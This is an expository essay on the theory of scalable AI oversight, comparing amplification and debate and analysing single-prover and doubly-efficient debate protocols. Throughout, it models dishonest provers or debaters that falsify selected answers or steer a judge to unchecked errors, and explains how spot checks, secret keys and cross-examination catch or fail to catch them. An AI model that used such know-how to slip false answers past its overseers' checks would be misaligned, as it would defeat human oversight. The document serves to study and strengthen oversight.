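The size of the messages explains most of the differences. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each person receives the full contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step and passes the result to the next copy. The memory must fit in a message of polynomial length, so the proof covers only PSPACE. In the follow-up, each question is about one small part of the memory at one step, such as the symbol the computer is reading at step $i$. To answer, a person needs only the computer's internal state and three neighbouring symbols at step $i-1$. The step number $2^{100}$ has about 30 digits, so the questions stay short even when the memory is exponentially large. A commenter on the original post had sketched much the same argument.

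Pointers remove the limit on message size. A pointer is a reference that a person can pass on without opening what it refers to. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research group Ought, gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to show to any one worker. With pointers, each worker opens only the part she needs. In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, the computer's memory becomes a chain of pointers that can be any length, and each person still does a single step.

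The EXP result doesn't contradict the PSPACE limit, because its proof uses a tree of exponential depth. If each round of training adds one level, the model would need exponentially many rounds to reach the bottom. Hubinger's definition avoids this by assuming that training has already reached its optimum. The results for the higher classes therefore depend on that assumption even more than the PSPACE result does, and they are a poor guide to which method would work better in practice.

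### Every branch or one branch

At polynomial depth, amplification and debate both reach PSPACE. Amplification combines the answers from all the branches of the tree, while debate follows a single branch that an opponent chooses.

Suppose a traveller wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge makes one comparison. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, with ten levels and 999 comparisons. The person using amplification also has to think of useful subquestions, whereas in a debate the opponent does this. However, amplification doesn't need a model that can find the flaw in another model's answer.

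The need to get every branch right is expensive. Suppose each question splits into ten, and each of those into ten more, for four levels. The tree then has 10,000 leaves. If a single wrong leaf spoils the final answer and people get each leaf right 99.9% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that the whole answer is right is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005.$$

An even chance of getting every leaf right would require about 99.993% accuracy on each. This calculation leaves out the 1,111 people higher up, who have to split the questions and combine the replies without a mistake.

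In a debate over the same tree, the judge looks at only one leaf, so if her errors are random, she decides correctly 99.9% of the time. Her average accuracy would be the same if there were instead ten leaves that people reliably get wrong. But a dishonest debater who knew which leaves those were could lead the debate to one of them and win every time.

Errors also accumulated when EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic. Working step by step, it got 66% of expressions right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. Splitting the work still helped a great deal, since GPT-3 got fewer than 2% of the three-level expressions right when it answered directly.

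One remedy is to ask for each answer several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and has a language model vote on each until one answer leads by $k$ votes. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

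With $p = 0.999$ and a lead of two votes, this leaves an error rate of about one in a million. The chance of getting all 10,000 leaves right rises from 0.00005 to about 0.99, and each leaf takes just over two votes on average. For a task of a million steps, the paper calculates that practical values of $k$ are enough even when nearly one vote in ten is wrong.

The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If everybody misreads a clause in the same way, more votes only make the wrong reading look more certain. Later work on debate adopts another remedy, which is to accept only arguments whose conclusions still hold when a few of their parts are wrong.

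### Whether real tasks split

Voting is useful only if the parts are self-contained, meaning that someone who has never seen the original problem can solve each one. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into such parts.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an early test from autumn 2018. They gave 103 programmers mathematical puzzles that one person would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve. Each programmer had ten minutes before handing over the notes and code to someone new. The group started 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle passed through 41 people, and a one-line bug remained in the code at the end. This is weak evidence against factored cognition, because only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players and nobody carefully compared the relay with people working alone. A participant later recalled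 sometimes spending all ten minutes reading what others had tried. Progress was easier when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought (2020) ran a test closer to the tree in the theory. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed, as in the 10,000-leaf example. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results, and another rule gave 55%.

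Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The full review showed that one of them was a college graduate, but the evidence about their ages was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge could assess the step carefully and still get it wrong.

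Recent results depend heavily on the kind of task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts, answer the parts it was confident about, pass the others to people and then combine the answers. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised accuracy over unaided people by 25 percentage points in reading long texts, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on factual questions. The samples were small, with about 30 questions on long texts and 15 from the exam. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, accuracy didn't change. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up the subject of a conversation, when people needed to judge whether an AI was acting deceptively.

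Even when each part is easy to judge, the answers can be hard to combine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses safety assessments that draw on many pieces of research with shared methods and assumptions. Suppose five studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. If the only doubt is about a measurement that all five used, the chance is one in ten. Five people who each read one study could report on it accurately, and the person combining their reports could still underestimate the chance that all five mislead by a factor of 10,000. She could ask another copy whether the studies have anything in common, but only if she thought to ask. Ought suggested letting people inspect the whole tree of questions and answers for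 problems that can't be seen from any one place in it. The tree is too large for one person to read, so they would have to split up the inspection too.

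## Why human judgment breaks the classical proof theorems

The proof of Shamir's theorem does not carry over to computations that depend on human judgment, because it relies on a complete description of the computation, and nobody has one for a person's judgment. Where such a description exists, a single prover can convince the judge of any true answer in PSPACE. She then needs neither an honest opponent, as in debate, nor a correct answer from every branch of a tree, as in amplification.

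### Checking a sum at random points

Shamir's proof builds on a technique that theorists call sum-check. Take one condition from the guest-list puzzle, that Ann and Ben may come together only if Dee comes too. Let $a$, $b$ and $d$ stand for the three guests, with 1 for coming and 0 for staying away. The polynomial

$$P(a,b,d) = 1 - ab(1-d)$$

equals 0 for the one forbidden list, Ann and Ben without Dee, and 1 for the other seven. Adding up $P$ over all eight lists therefore counts the permissible ones.

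Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the count is 8. With three guests the judge could add up the terms herself, but with a hundred there would be about $10^{30}$ of them. Instead, she asks the prover to sum over $b$ and $d$ only and send the resulting polynomial in $a$. The true polynomial is $4-a$, because there are four permissible lists without Ann and three with her. The prover can't send it, because its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 3, which add up to 7. It has to send a different straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, such as the constant 4.

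The judge now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 37, and sets $a=37$. This doesn't correspond to any guest list, but both polynomials still have a value there. The prover's polynomial gives 4 and the true one gives $-33$. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line matches the true one at the judge's random point with probability at most 1/101.

The prover must now defend the false claim that $P(37,b,d)$ adds up to 4 over the four choices of $b$ and $d$. The judge does the same with $b$, picking 58, and then with $d$, picking 12. If the prover keeps sending constants, it ends up claiming that $P(37,58,12)=1$. The judge puts the three numbers into the formula and gets 23,607.

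Over the three rounds, the prover escapes detection with a probability of at most 3 in 101, and the judge can make this probability as small as they like by using a wider range of numbers. With a hundred guests, the check takes only a hundred rounds. With several conditions, the judge multiplies their polynomials together. The prover then sends curves instead of straight lines, but two different curves of degree $k$ still cross at most $k$ times.

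Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan used this method to show that a prover can convince the judge that the number of permissible lists is zero. Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE by also turning "there is" and "for every" into arithmetic, with extra rounds to keep the degrees low.

### Questions that have no answer

The judge's last step was to compute $P(37,58,12)$. Suppose there is no formula, and the host looks at a list and says whether it will do. The judge can ask the host about Ann and Ben, but she can't ask about a party of 37 Anns, 58 Bens and 12 Dees. Some polynomial still matches the host's verdict on every real list, but to find its value at $(37,58,12)$ she would in general need the host's verdict on all the real lists, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

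A theorem relativizes if it stays true when the judge and the provers can all consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. It is false for almost all oracles, meaning that if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, the theorem fails with probability 1. Even the earlier result of Lund and his co-authors fails for almost all oracles.

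In the guest list example, suppose there are a hundred possible guests and the prover claims that the host would reject every list. If the host would accept exactly one, the prover can still behave exactly as it would if the claim were true. The judge can ask the host about a few thousand lists, but she has almost no chance of finding that one among about $10^{30}$. Any protocol that convinces her when the claim is true will therefore also convince her when it is false. In a debate, however, Bob can name the acceptable list and the judge can ask the host about it.

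The debate theorem holds for every oracle, because the halving argument doesn't depend on how each step of the computation is carried out. After a hundred halvings, the debaters disagree about a single step. If that step is a question to the host, the judge asks the host.

The PCP theorem, another result from the early 1990s, also breaks down. Under this theorem, the solution to any problem in NP can be rewritten so that a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of noticing a false claim. This would save a human judge a lot of time, but the original proof also encodes solutions as polynomials. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) describes an oracle, constructed by Fortnow, with which, for any fixed power of the input's length, some problem in NP requires the judge to read more bits than that.

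These failures don't make the original theorems doubtful. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, surprised the field. A few years earlier, he and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which interactive proofs are much weaker, and many theorists took such constructions as evidence of what was true without an oracle. Shamir's theorem showed that this evidence could be misleading when a proof uses the computation's description.

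In AI oversight, though, the oracle cannot be left out. The alignment team at AISI made this a rule in 2025. Chen and colleagues quote its statement that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize". The rule is a heuristic, because human judgments are not random. Someone who objects to one clause of a contract will usually object to a similar clause. The theorem of Chang and colleagues therefore does not rule out a single-prover protocol for human judgment, but such a protocol would have to exploit some known regularity in what people say.

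One way to get a complete description of human judgment is to train a neural network to imitate human ratings. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists several systems that can prove the outputs of neural networks, including large language models. Such a proof would establish how the imitation rated a contract, but not whether people would agree with the rating.

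### When every answer matters

Chang and colleagues considered problems that nobody could solve in a reasonable time. Barbara and colleagues showed that a single prover also has trouble with computations that an AI model could easily do.

Suppose a computation asks a random oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output. A cheating prover picks one question at random and sends the messages an honest prover would send if the oracle had given the opposite answer to it. The judge has no reason to reject these messages unless she asks the oracle that question herself. If she asks 100 of the 10,000 questions, she catches the cheat about 1% of the time.

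Barbara and colleagues proved that for computations of $t$ steps with a random oracle, no single-prover protocol works in general if the number of questions the judge asks grows more slowly than $t$. Longer conversations don't help, and neither does letting the judge do far more ordinary computing than the original computation took. Assuming that cheating provers have limited computing power doesn't help either, because the cheating prover in their proof does no more work than an honest one. If the claim is that some solution exists, the prover's messages must also grow at least in proportion to $t$, even when the judge may ask many more than $t$ questions.

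### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues get around this limit by spot-checking computations that they call $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong.

For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the computation uses 10,000 human judgments. A false output needs more than 100 wrong ones. If the judge checks 500 at random, she misses them all with a probability below

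$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or less than 1%. She would need no more checks for a computation with a million judgments. However, the number of checks grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A computation that tolerates only 0.1% of wrong answers needs about 5,000 checks for the same confidence, and if a single wrong answer in 10,000 matters, she might as well ask all the questions.

The prover must not be able to change its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. The judge also has to know that the output follows from the answers, which she can't work out herself. The simplest of the protocols for robust computations deals with both problems in four steps:

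1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry and show that it matches the fingerprint.
2. Using a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation outputs yes when run with the answers on the list.
3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
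4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

The second step needs no oracle because it concerns only a program and a list. Both have complete descriptions, so the classical techniques apply. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the judge asks 200 questions. A false claim passes a single run less than half the time, and the judge can make that chance as small as she wants by repeating the run.

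The protocol's weak point is that many lists share each fingerprint. It assumes that no cheat has enough computing power to find two lists with the same fingerprint. A cheat with unlimited power could find two and choose which to reveal after seeing what the judge wanted to check.

### Protection against unlimited cheats

To protect against provers of any power, Chen and colleagues replace the fingerprint with an interactive proof of proximity, which lets a judge check a long list by reading only a few entries. The guarantee is weaker, because she will probably reject a list that differs in many places from every valid one but may accept a list that is almost valid.

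Robustness makes the weaker guarantee sufficient. A list is valid if the computation outputs yes when run with its answers. If the correct output is no, every valid list differs from the true list in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its entries, so the judge would probably reject the true list if she could read entries from it. She has to get the entries from the prover, so she checks each answer by asking the oracle the same question. She must also check that the prover hasn't swapped the question for an easier one. If the computation fixes all its questions in advance, an ordinary program can work them out from the input, and a classical interactive proof is enough to check them.

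Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. A contract review might first ask people which clauses are ambiguous, then ask whether the client could accept either reading of each ambiguous clause. To check a second-level question, the judge needs to know that it follows from the first-level answers. She therefore runs another proof of proximity on the first-level list. With more levels, she works backwards in the same way until only the original input is left.

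This creates a new problem, because the step from one level to the next may not be robust even if the whole computation is. Two first-level lists that differ in a single answer can lead to different second-level questions, and the prover could choose between them as it went along. The prover therefore has to send a checksum of each level's list at the start. Among the lists that differ from a given one in only a few places, at most one has the right checksum, so the prover can't switch later.

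Chen and colleagues give the resource requirements below, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors and the repetition needed for extra confidence. Here $n$ is the length of the input, $\ell$ is the number of questions in the full computation, $d$ is the number of levels, and $D$ is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

| Computation | Cheats it withstands | Questions to the oracle | Judge's computing time | Rounds |
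|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n$ | $D$ |
| Robust, $d$ levels of questions | Unlimited | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, any number of levels | Polynomial time | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | $n$ | $\log n$ |

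Protecting against cheaters with unlimited computing power mostly requires more computing time and more rounds. Human effort rises only with the number of levels in the computation, so for a computation with three levels, people would answer very roughly three times as many questions.

### Oracles that are polynomials

The last row of the table covers computations that need not be robust. The oracle must instead be a low-degree polynomial that can also be evaluated at points that correspond to no ordinary question. *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009) traces oracles with this kind of structure back to Fortnow, who showed that many of the theorems that fail for ordinary oracles hold for his.

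The prover commits to two polynomials, $G$ and $F$. $G$ gives the computation's first question to the oracle at 1, its second at 2, and so on, and $F$ gives the claimed answers at the same points. The prover then uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation outputs yes with these questions and answers. The judge picks a random point $u$, learns $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ from the prover, and asks the oracle one question, $G(u)$, to check $F(u)$. If any of the prover's answers is wrong, $F$ differs from the polynomial of true answers, and the two agree at very few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and $2^{128}$ possible points, the judge has about a $3\times10^{-31}$ chance of missing the difference.

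This is sum-check again, and human judgment raises the same difficulty, because no person could answer the question $G(u)$, which is a mathematical blend of all the real questions. Chen and colleagues suggest a database, such as a copy of the web, as a more suitable oracle, because a standard construction extends any table of data to a low-degree polynomial. But computing one extended value can require reading the whole table, and the judge has to trust whoever does it. Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

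### What replaces the honest opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They are only partly right about ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate protocols in which the honest debater must win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent of unlimited power. The honest debater still has to be able to carry out the computation, but it doesn't have to be as capable as its opponent.

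If both debaters keep quiet about a bad clause in a contract, the judge approves the contract. In the single-prover protocols, she can rely on her own checks whatever the prover does, and an uncooperative prover can do little more than fail to convince her of something true.

In return, the task has to be robust, and many important tasks aren't. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This averages out random mistakes but does little against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose one of the contract's 10,000 clauses is bad and makes the contract unacceptable. With one judgment per clause, the prover has to falsify one answer, and 500 random checks find it 5% of the time. If five people judge each clause, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 50,000, and 500 checks find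 at least one of them about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make redundancy precise and which realistic tasks are robust.

For some tasks, a few wrong judgments clearly can't change the conclusion. If 70% of 10,000 customer complaints received a fair reply, a prover would have to falsify more than 2,000 judgments to make it look as though most did not. But the judge could answer a question this simple without a prover, by sampling the complaints herself. The protocols are useful when a long computation lies between the individual judgments and the conclusion. Even then, the judge needs a full description of that computation, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people can't specify step by step.

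A newer result, Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), removes the conversation between prover and judge. The prover attaches a short proof to a robust computation and updates it after every step, which suits an AI system that works with a user over a long period. The judge checks the proof with a secret key that determines which answers she will look at. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and she wants cryptographic confidence (an error of about $2^{-128}$), simple sampling would take about 8,800 checks. That is 88% of the judgments in a computation that uses 10,000 of them, but less than 1% in one that uses a million.

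The key has to stay secret, because a cheat who could work out which 500 of 10,000 answers the judge will check would get those right and falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai prove this formally, using a computation that only takes the majority of the oracle's answers. Robustness alone does not allow a proof, however long, that anybody can check by a fixed procedure with few questions, unless the public information shared in advance is about as long as the input.

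Goldwasser and Kalai, like Chiesa and colleagues, also describe a way to do without robustness or opponents. The oracle adds a digital signature to each answer, and the prover shows that it ran the computation on signed answers. A cheating prover can't forge a signature, so the judge doesn't need to ask anything, even if the output depends on every answer. She does have to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe.

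Signatures also help with confidential data. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights but shouldn't see the medical records. They prove that when a check depends on an oracle, neither a single prover nor a debate can keep such data hidden in general, because querying the oracle can reveal the data. If a physician signs each judgment, the employer can check the conclusion without seeing the records.

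Signing answers is easy for a database or a laboratory instrument, but for human judgment it gives up the main saving of the other protocols. In those protocols, the prover can predict most of what people would say, and people answer only the questions the judge checks. Predictions are unsigned, so if a computation uses 10,000 human judgments and each must be signed, people have to make all 10,000.

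## Debate with provers of limited computing power

A debater can point out one bad clause among the 10,000 in a contract, which a single prover could probably hide. But the debate theorems of 2018 assume that the debater has unlimited computing power. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented work on what debate can still achieve if the honest side has to win with a feasible amount of computation. They call this doubly-efficient debate.

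### What each side may spend

The name comes from research on delegated computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, consider a client who hands a computation to a server and wants proof that the result is correct. They call the honest server a "muggle", the Harry Potter word for a person without magic, because it is limited to polynomial time. The client must check the proof in time nearly proportional to the length of the input.

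Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by three quantities: the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number $q$ of questions the judge puts to people. Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob that it is no. The protocol works if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is yes, an honest Alice who stays within her time limit convinces the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
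- When the answer is no, an honest Bob who stays within his limit keeps the probability that the judge says yes down to at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

Here $c$ is above one half and $s$ is below it. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater runs in polynomial time, the judge runs in time at most linear in the length of the input and of a single question to a person, and $q$ grows more slowly than the input's length, or ideally stays constant.

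"Whatever Bob does" includes strategies that take unlimited computing power. The definition limits the honest debater's computation because no real model could follow an honest strategy that won only by trying every possible solution. It doesn't limit the dishonest debater's because a guarantee that held only against an equally limited opponent would depend on how much computation a dishonest model could put into its lies, which the people overseeing it may not know. The definition formalizes the hope from 2018 that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

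### Two protocols for fixed judgments

The paper's running example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives the model a plan in ordinary English:

1. Search the literature for studies of the subject.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
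3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
4. Measure where the differences between the studies come from.

The plan is the program, and the oracle, which stands for human judgment, answers whether a study has a clear flaw. If the search finds 2,000 studies, the model carries out the plan by predicting 2,000 human verdicts and doing the rest by ordinary computation. Nobody has a reason to trust the result without checking the predictions, and checking them all would take 2,000 human judgments.

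If people always give the same verdict on the same study, the debaters can use the halving method from the PSPACE proof. At each midpoint, Alice describes the state of the review, including the studies kept so far and the data taken from them. A review of a million steps takes twenty halvings, after which the judge needs at most one human verdict.

In the PSPACE proof, the computation could run for $2^{100}$ steps. Here it runs for a feasible number of steps, $T$, so Alice can carry out the whole review once and look up each midpoint. To decide which half to dispute, Bob runs one half from its starting point and the other from Alice's claimed midpoint. That takes $T$ steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and fewer than $2T$ in all.

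The judge has to read one full description of the review for each halving. If a description is $S$ bits long, her work grows as $S\log T$. The best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, takes the judge time proportional to $S^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work for computations that consult people. It is an open question whether a single prover can do as well as the debate.

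With cross-examination, the judge doesn't need to read these descriptions. The protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the entire review.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the disputed one follows from them. If it is a human verdict, she asks a person.

Bob can find a mistake by carrying out the review himself and looking for the first place where Alice's transcript differs from his. Suppose they first differ on study 814, which Alice judged to have no clear flaw. The judge reads what Alice quoted from that study, asks one person whether it has a clear flaw, and rules for Bob if the person says it does. The judge never looks at the other 1,999 studies.

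Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater in this protocol. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one entry in her transcript must be wrong, no matter how she produced it. If her transcript is correct, every entry passes the check, so Bob has no error to point to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used the same method in *Debate is efficient with your time*, with the gates of a circuit in place of the steps of a plan. If the circuit is small enough to evaluate, the honest debaters also need only a feasible amount of computation, but they need unlimited power when the protocol has to cover all of PSPACE.

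The table gives the bounds, up to constant factors, for these two protocols and for a third, in which human answers vary. Here $\ell$ is the length of a question to a person, and $K$ measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed judgments | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | 1 |
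| Full transcript, fixed judgments | $T\log T$ | $\ell\log T$ | 1 |
| Full transcript, varying judgments | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+\ell\log T$ | $K^2$ |

The factor $\log T$ appears because it takes about $\log_2 T$ bits to name one position in a transcript of $T$ entries.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. The third protocol therefore treats each human answer as random, as if the judge picked a person at random and asked them. This makes the plan's output random too, and the probability that it is yes must be above two thirds if the right answer is yes and below one third if it is no.

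For each entry in the transcript, the debaters go through one round:

1. Alice states the probability that a random person would say yes. For example, she claims that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in study 814.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the models, so neither debater can choose a number after seeing the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records that the study is flawed. Otherwise she records that it isn't.
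4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the round.

If the debaters choose 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, so the review excludes study 814. If Alice tossed the coin alone, she could exclude every study that found no benefit from caffeine and blame chance. With two numbers, the result is random as long as at least one debater chooses at random.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability she claimed, and otherwise Bob wins. The debaters are therefore arguing about how many people would see a flaw, and the judge never has to decide whether there is one. If Bob lets every round pass, the judge accepts the last entry in the transcript as the answer without asking anyone.

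Bob cannot gain by stopping an honest Alice at random, because she then wins at least 98% of the time. A dishonest Alice has two options. If one of her probabilities is far from the truth, Bob stops the debate and she almost certainly loses. If all of them are only slightly wrong, the judge can't detect the errors, and the proof has to show that together they cannot change the result by much. When the right answer is no, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the probability that the judge says yes by

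$$\frac13+\frac1{150}+\frac1{25}+\frac1{50}=\frac25.$$

The first term is the chance that the plan itself gives the wrong answer. The second is the most that undetected small errors can add, and the other two allow for unlucky samples. When the right answer is yes, the judge answers yes with probability at least 3/5.

To raise this to 99% by repeating the debate and going with the majority, the judge would need about 130 runs.

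### Small errors that add up

The term 1/150 depends on a restriction on the plan. Let $O$ stand for people's real answers, and $O'$ for any other set of answer probabilities. The program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every input $x$ and every $O'$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\,\sup_z\bigl|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

In other words, if each question's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability that the program outputs yes changes by less than $K$ percentage points.

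Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions to which everybody answers no, and Alice falsely claims that one person in 1,000 would say yes to each. If the program picks one question at random and outputs the answer, her claims raise the probability that it outputs yes from zero to 0.1%, and $K$ is about 1. But if the program outputs whether the number of yeses is odd, her claims raise that probability to 43%, and $K$ is about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar contrast between the average of many answers and their parity, and suggest that asking for the parity is almost meaningless when every answer is slightly uncertain.

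A program of $T$ steps can have a $K$ as large as a fixed multiple of $T$. The number of human answers grows as $K^2$, so the protocol saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Some ordinary computations do not meet this condition. In a majority vote over 1,000 questions on which people are evenly split, a small shift in every probability has a large effect on the outcome, and $K$ is about 25. $K$ grows as the square root of the number of questions, so the protocol saves no human effort however long the computation is. But if three quarters of people would say yes to each question, $K$ stays below about 4 for any number of questions. A review of caffeine studies would similarly have a small $K$ if the evidence pointed clearly one way, and a large one if it were finely balanced.

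The contract example has a large $K$ if the program asks one person about each of the 10,000 clauses and rejects the contract if anybody objects. If everybody accepts every clause, but Alice claims a 0.01% chance of an objection to each, the probability of rejection rises from zero to 63%. The program can avoid this by asking a hundred people about each clause and counting only majority objections, which lowers $K$ from about 10,000 to about 3. The debaters then have to predict a hundred times as many answers, but the number of answers the judge needs from real people depends on $K$, not on the length of the transcript. Majority votes did little for the single-prover protocols, but they help in a debate because Bob can point to a false answer wherever it occurs.

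### Twenty million answers to one question

If $K$ is fixed, the theorem guarantees that the judge needs only a constant number of human answers. The published protocol specifies that number. It sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$, and if Bob disputes a round, the judge collects

$$r = 192\,d^2\log 100$$

answers to the disputed question. The proof uses powers of $e$, so the logarithm is the natural one. For $K=1$, this gives $d=150$ and

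$$r = 192\times 22{,}500\times 4.605 \approx 19.9\text{ million}.$$

At one minute each, these answers would take about 330,000 hours, or 165 years of full-time work. Having people carry out the whole caffeine review once would take only 2,000 judgments, about a ten-thousandth as many. The number of answers is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation. A single disputed debate saves effort over having people answer every question once only if the computation uses more than about 20 million judgments, or two billion with $K=10$.

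The number is so large because the proof requires great precision. With $K=1$, the judge accepts Alice's claim of 75% only if the measured share is within 1/600 of it, or about 0.17 percentage points. Much of the number's size comes from constants in the proof that are larger than necessary, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not minimize them. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the number to about 3.3 million without changing the protocol.

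Looser tolerances greatly reduce the number of answers the judge needs. Suppose $K=1$ and honest debaters predict people's answers perfectly. The judge asks 920 people, so the share she measures is within five percentage points of the true share at least 98% of the time, and she accepts any claim within five points of her measurement. An honest Alice then nearly always survives a dispute, and Bob can safely dispute any claim that is wrong by ten points or more. Smaller errors can raise the probability of a false yes by at most ten points, from 33% to 43%, and unlucky samples add about two more. The total is still below one half, so repeating the debate gives the right answer. Collecting 920 answers is feasible for one important question, but it is a lot for one training example. The number also still grows in proportion to $K^2$, so with $K=10$ the judge would need about 92,000 answers.

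The proof checker Lean has certified a version of the theorem with different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure which constants to trust to use the Lean version's. The project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains that the Lean proof establishes correctness and counts questions to the oracle, but does not cover memory or other computing time. The proof also uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem a little stronger. In the code, Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the coin toss, and the protocol supplies the randomness, so the debaters don't have to contribute random numbers. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

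### Letting the model write the plan

So far the researcher has supplied the plan. She could instead ask the model whether caffeine improves learning, and tell it to produce a plan, justify each part and carry it out. The protocol then starts with an extra step, in which Alice writes down her plan and its justification. Complexity theorists call this text a witness. The program that the debaters argue about now first checks whether people would find each point of the justification clearly correct, and then executes the plan. Bob can dispute a step in either part.

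This extends debate from problems that a program can solve with human help to problems whose solutions a program can check with human help. It is the step from P to NP with human judgment added. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where a model proposes a plan and gives a long justification for why it will have the desired outcome. The bounds stay essentially the same, but $T$ is now the time needed to check the justification and carry out the plan.

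The time limits apply only to debaters who already have the plan. Finding it may take much longer, and if no model can find a good plan, Alice loses even though one exists. A dishonest Alice can also look for a bad plan that people would approve step by step. Bob can't win against such a plan, because the judge would ask people about whichever step he disputed, and they would approve it. Irving has explained that the complexity models assume that running the full procedure, with people answering every question, would give a safe answer. Debate can at most reproduce that answer with less work.

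### What the debaters have to be able to do

Both honest debaters must be able to predict what people would say, since only the judge consults real people. After training, debates run without human answers, and the user trusts Alice's conclusion as long as Bob doesn't dispute it. The user therefore depends on Bob's predictions as well as Alice's.

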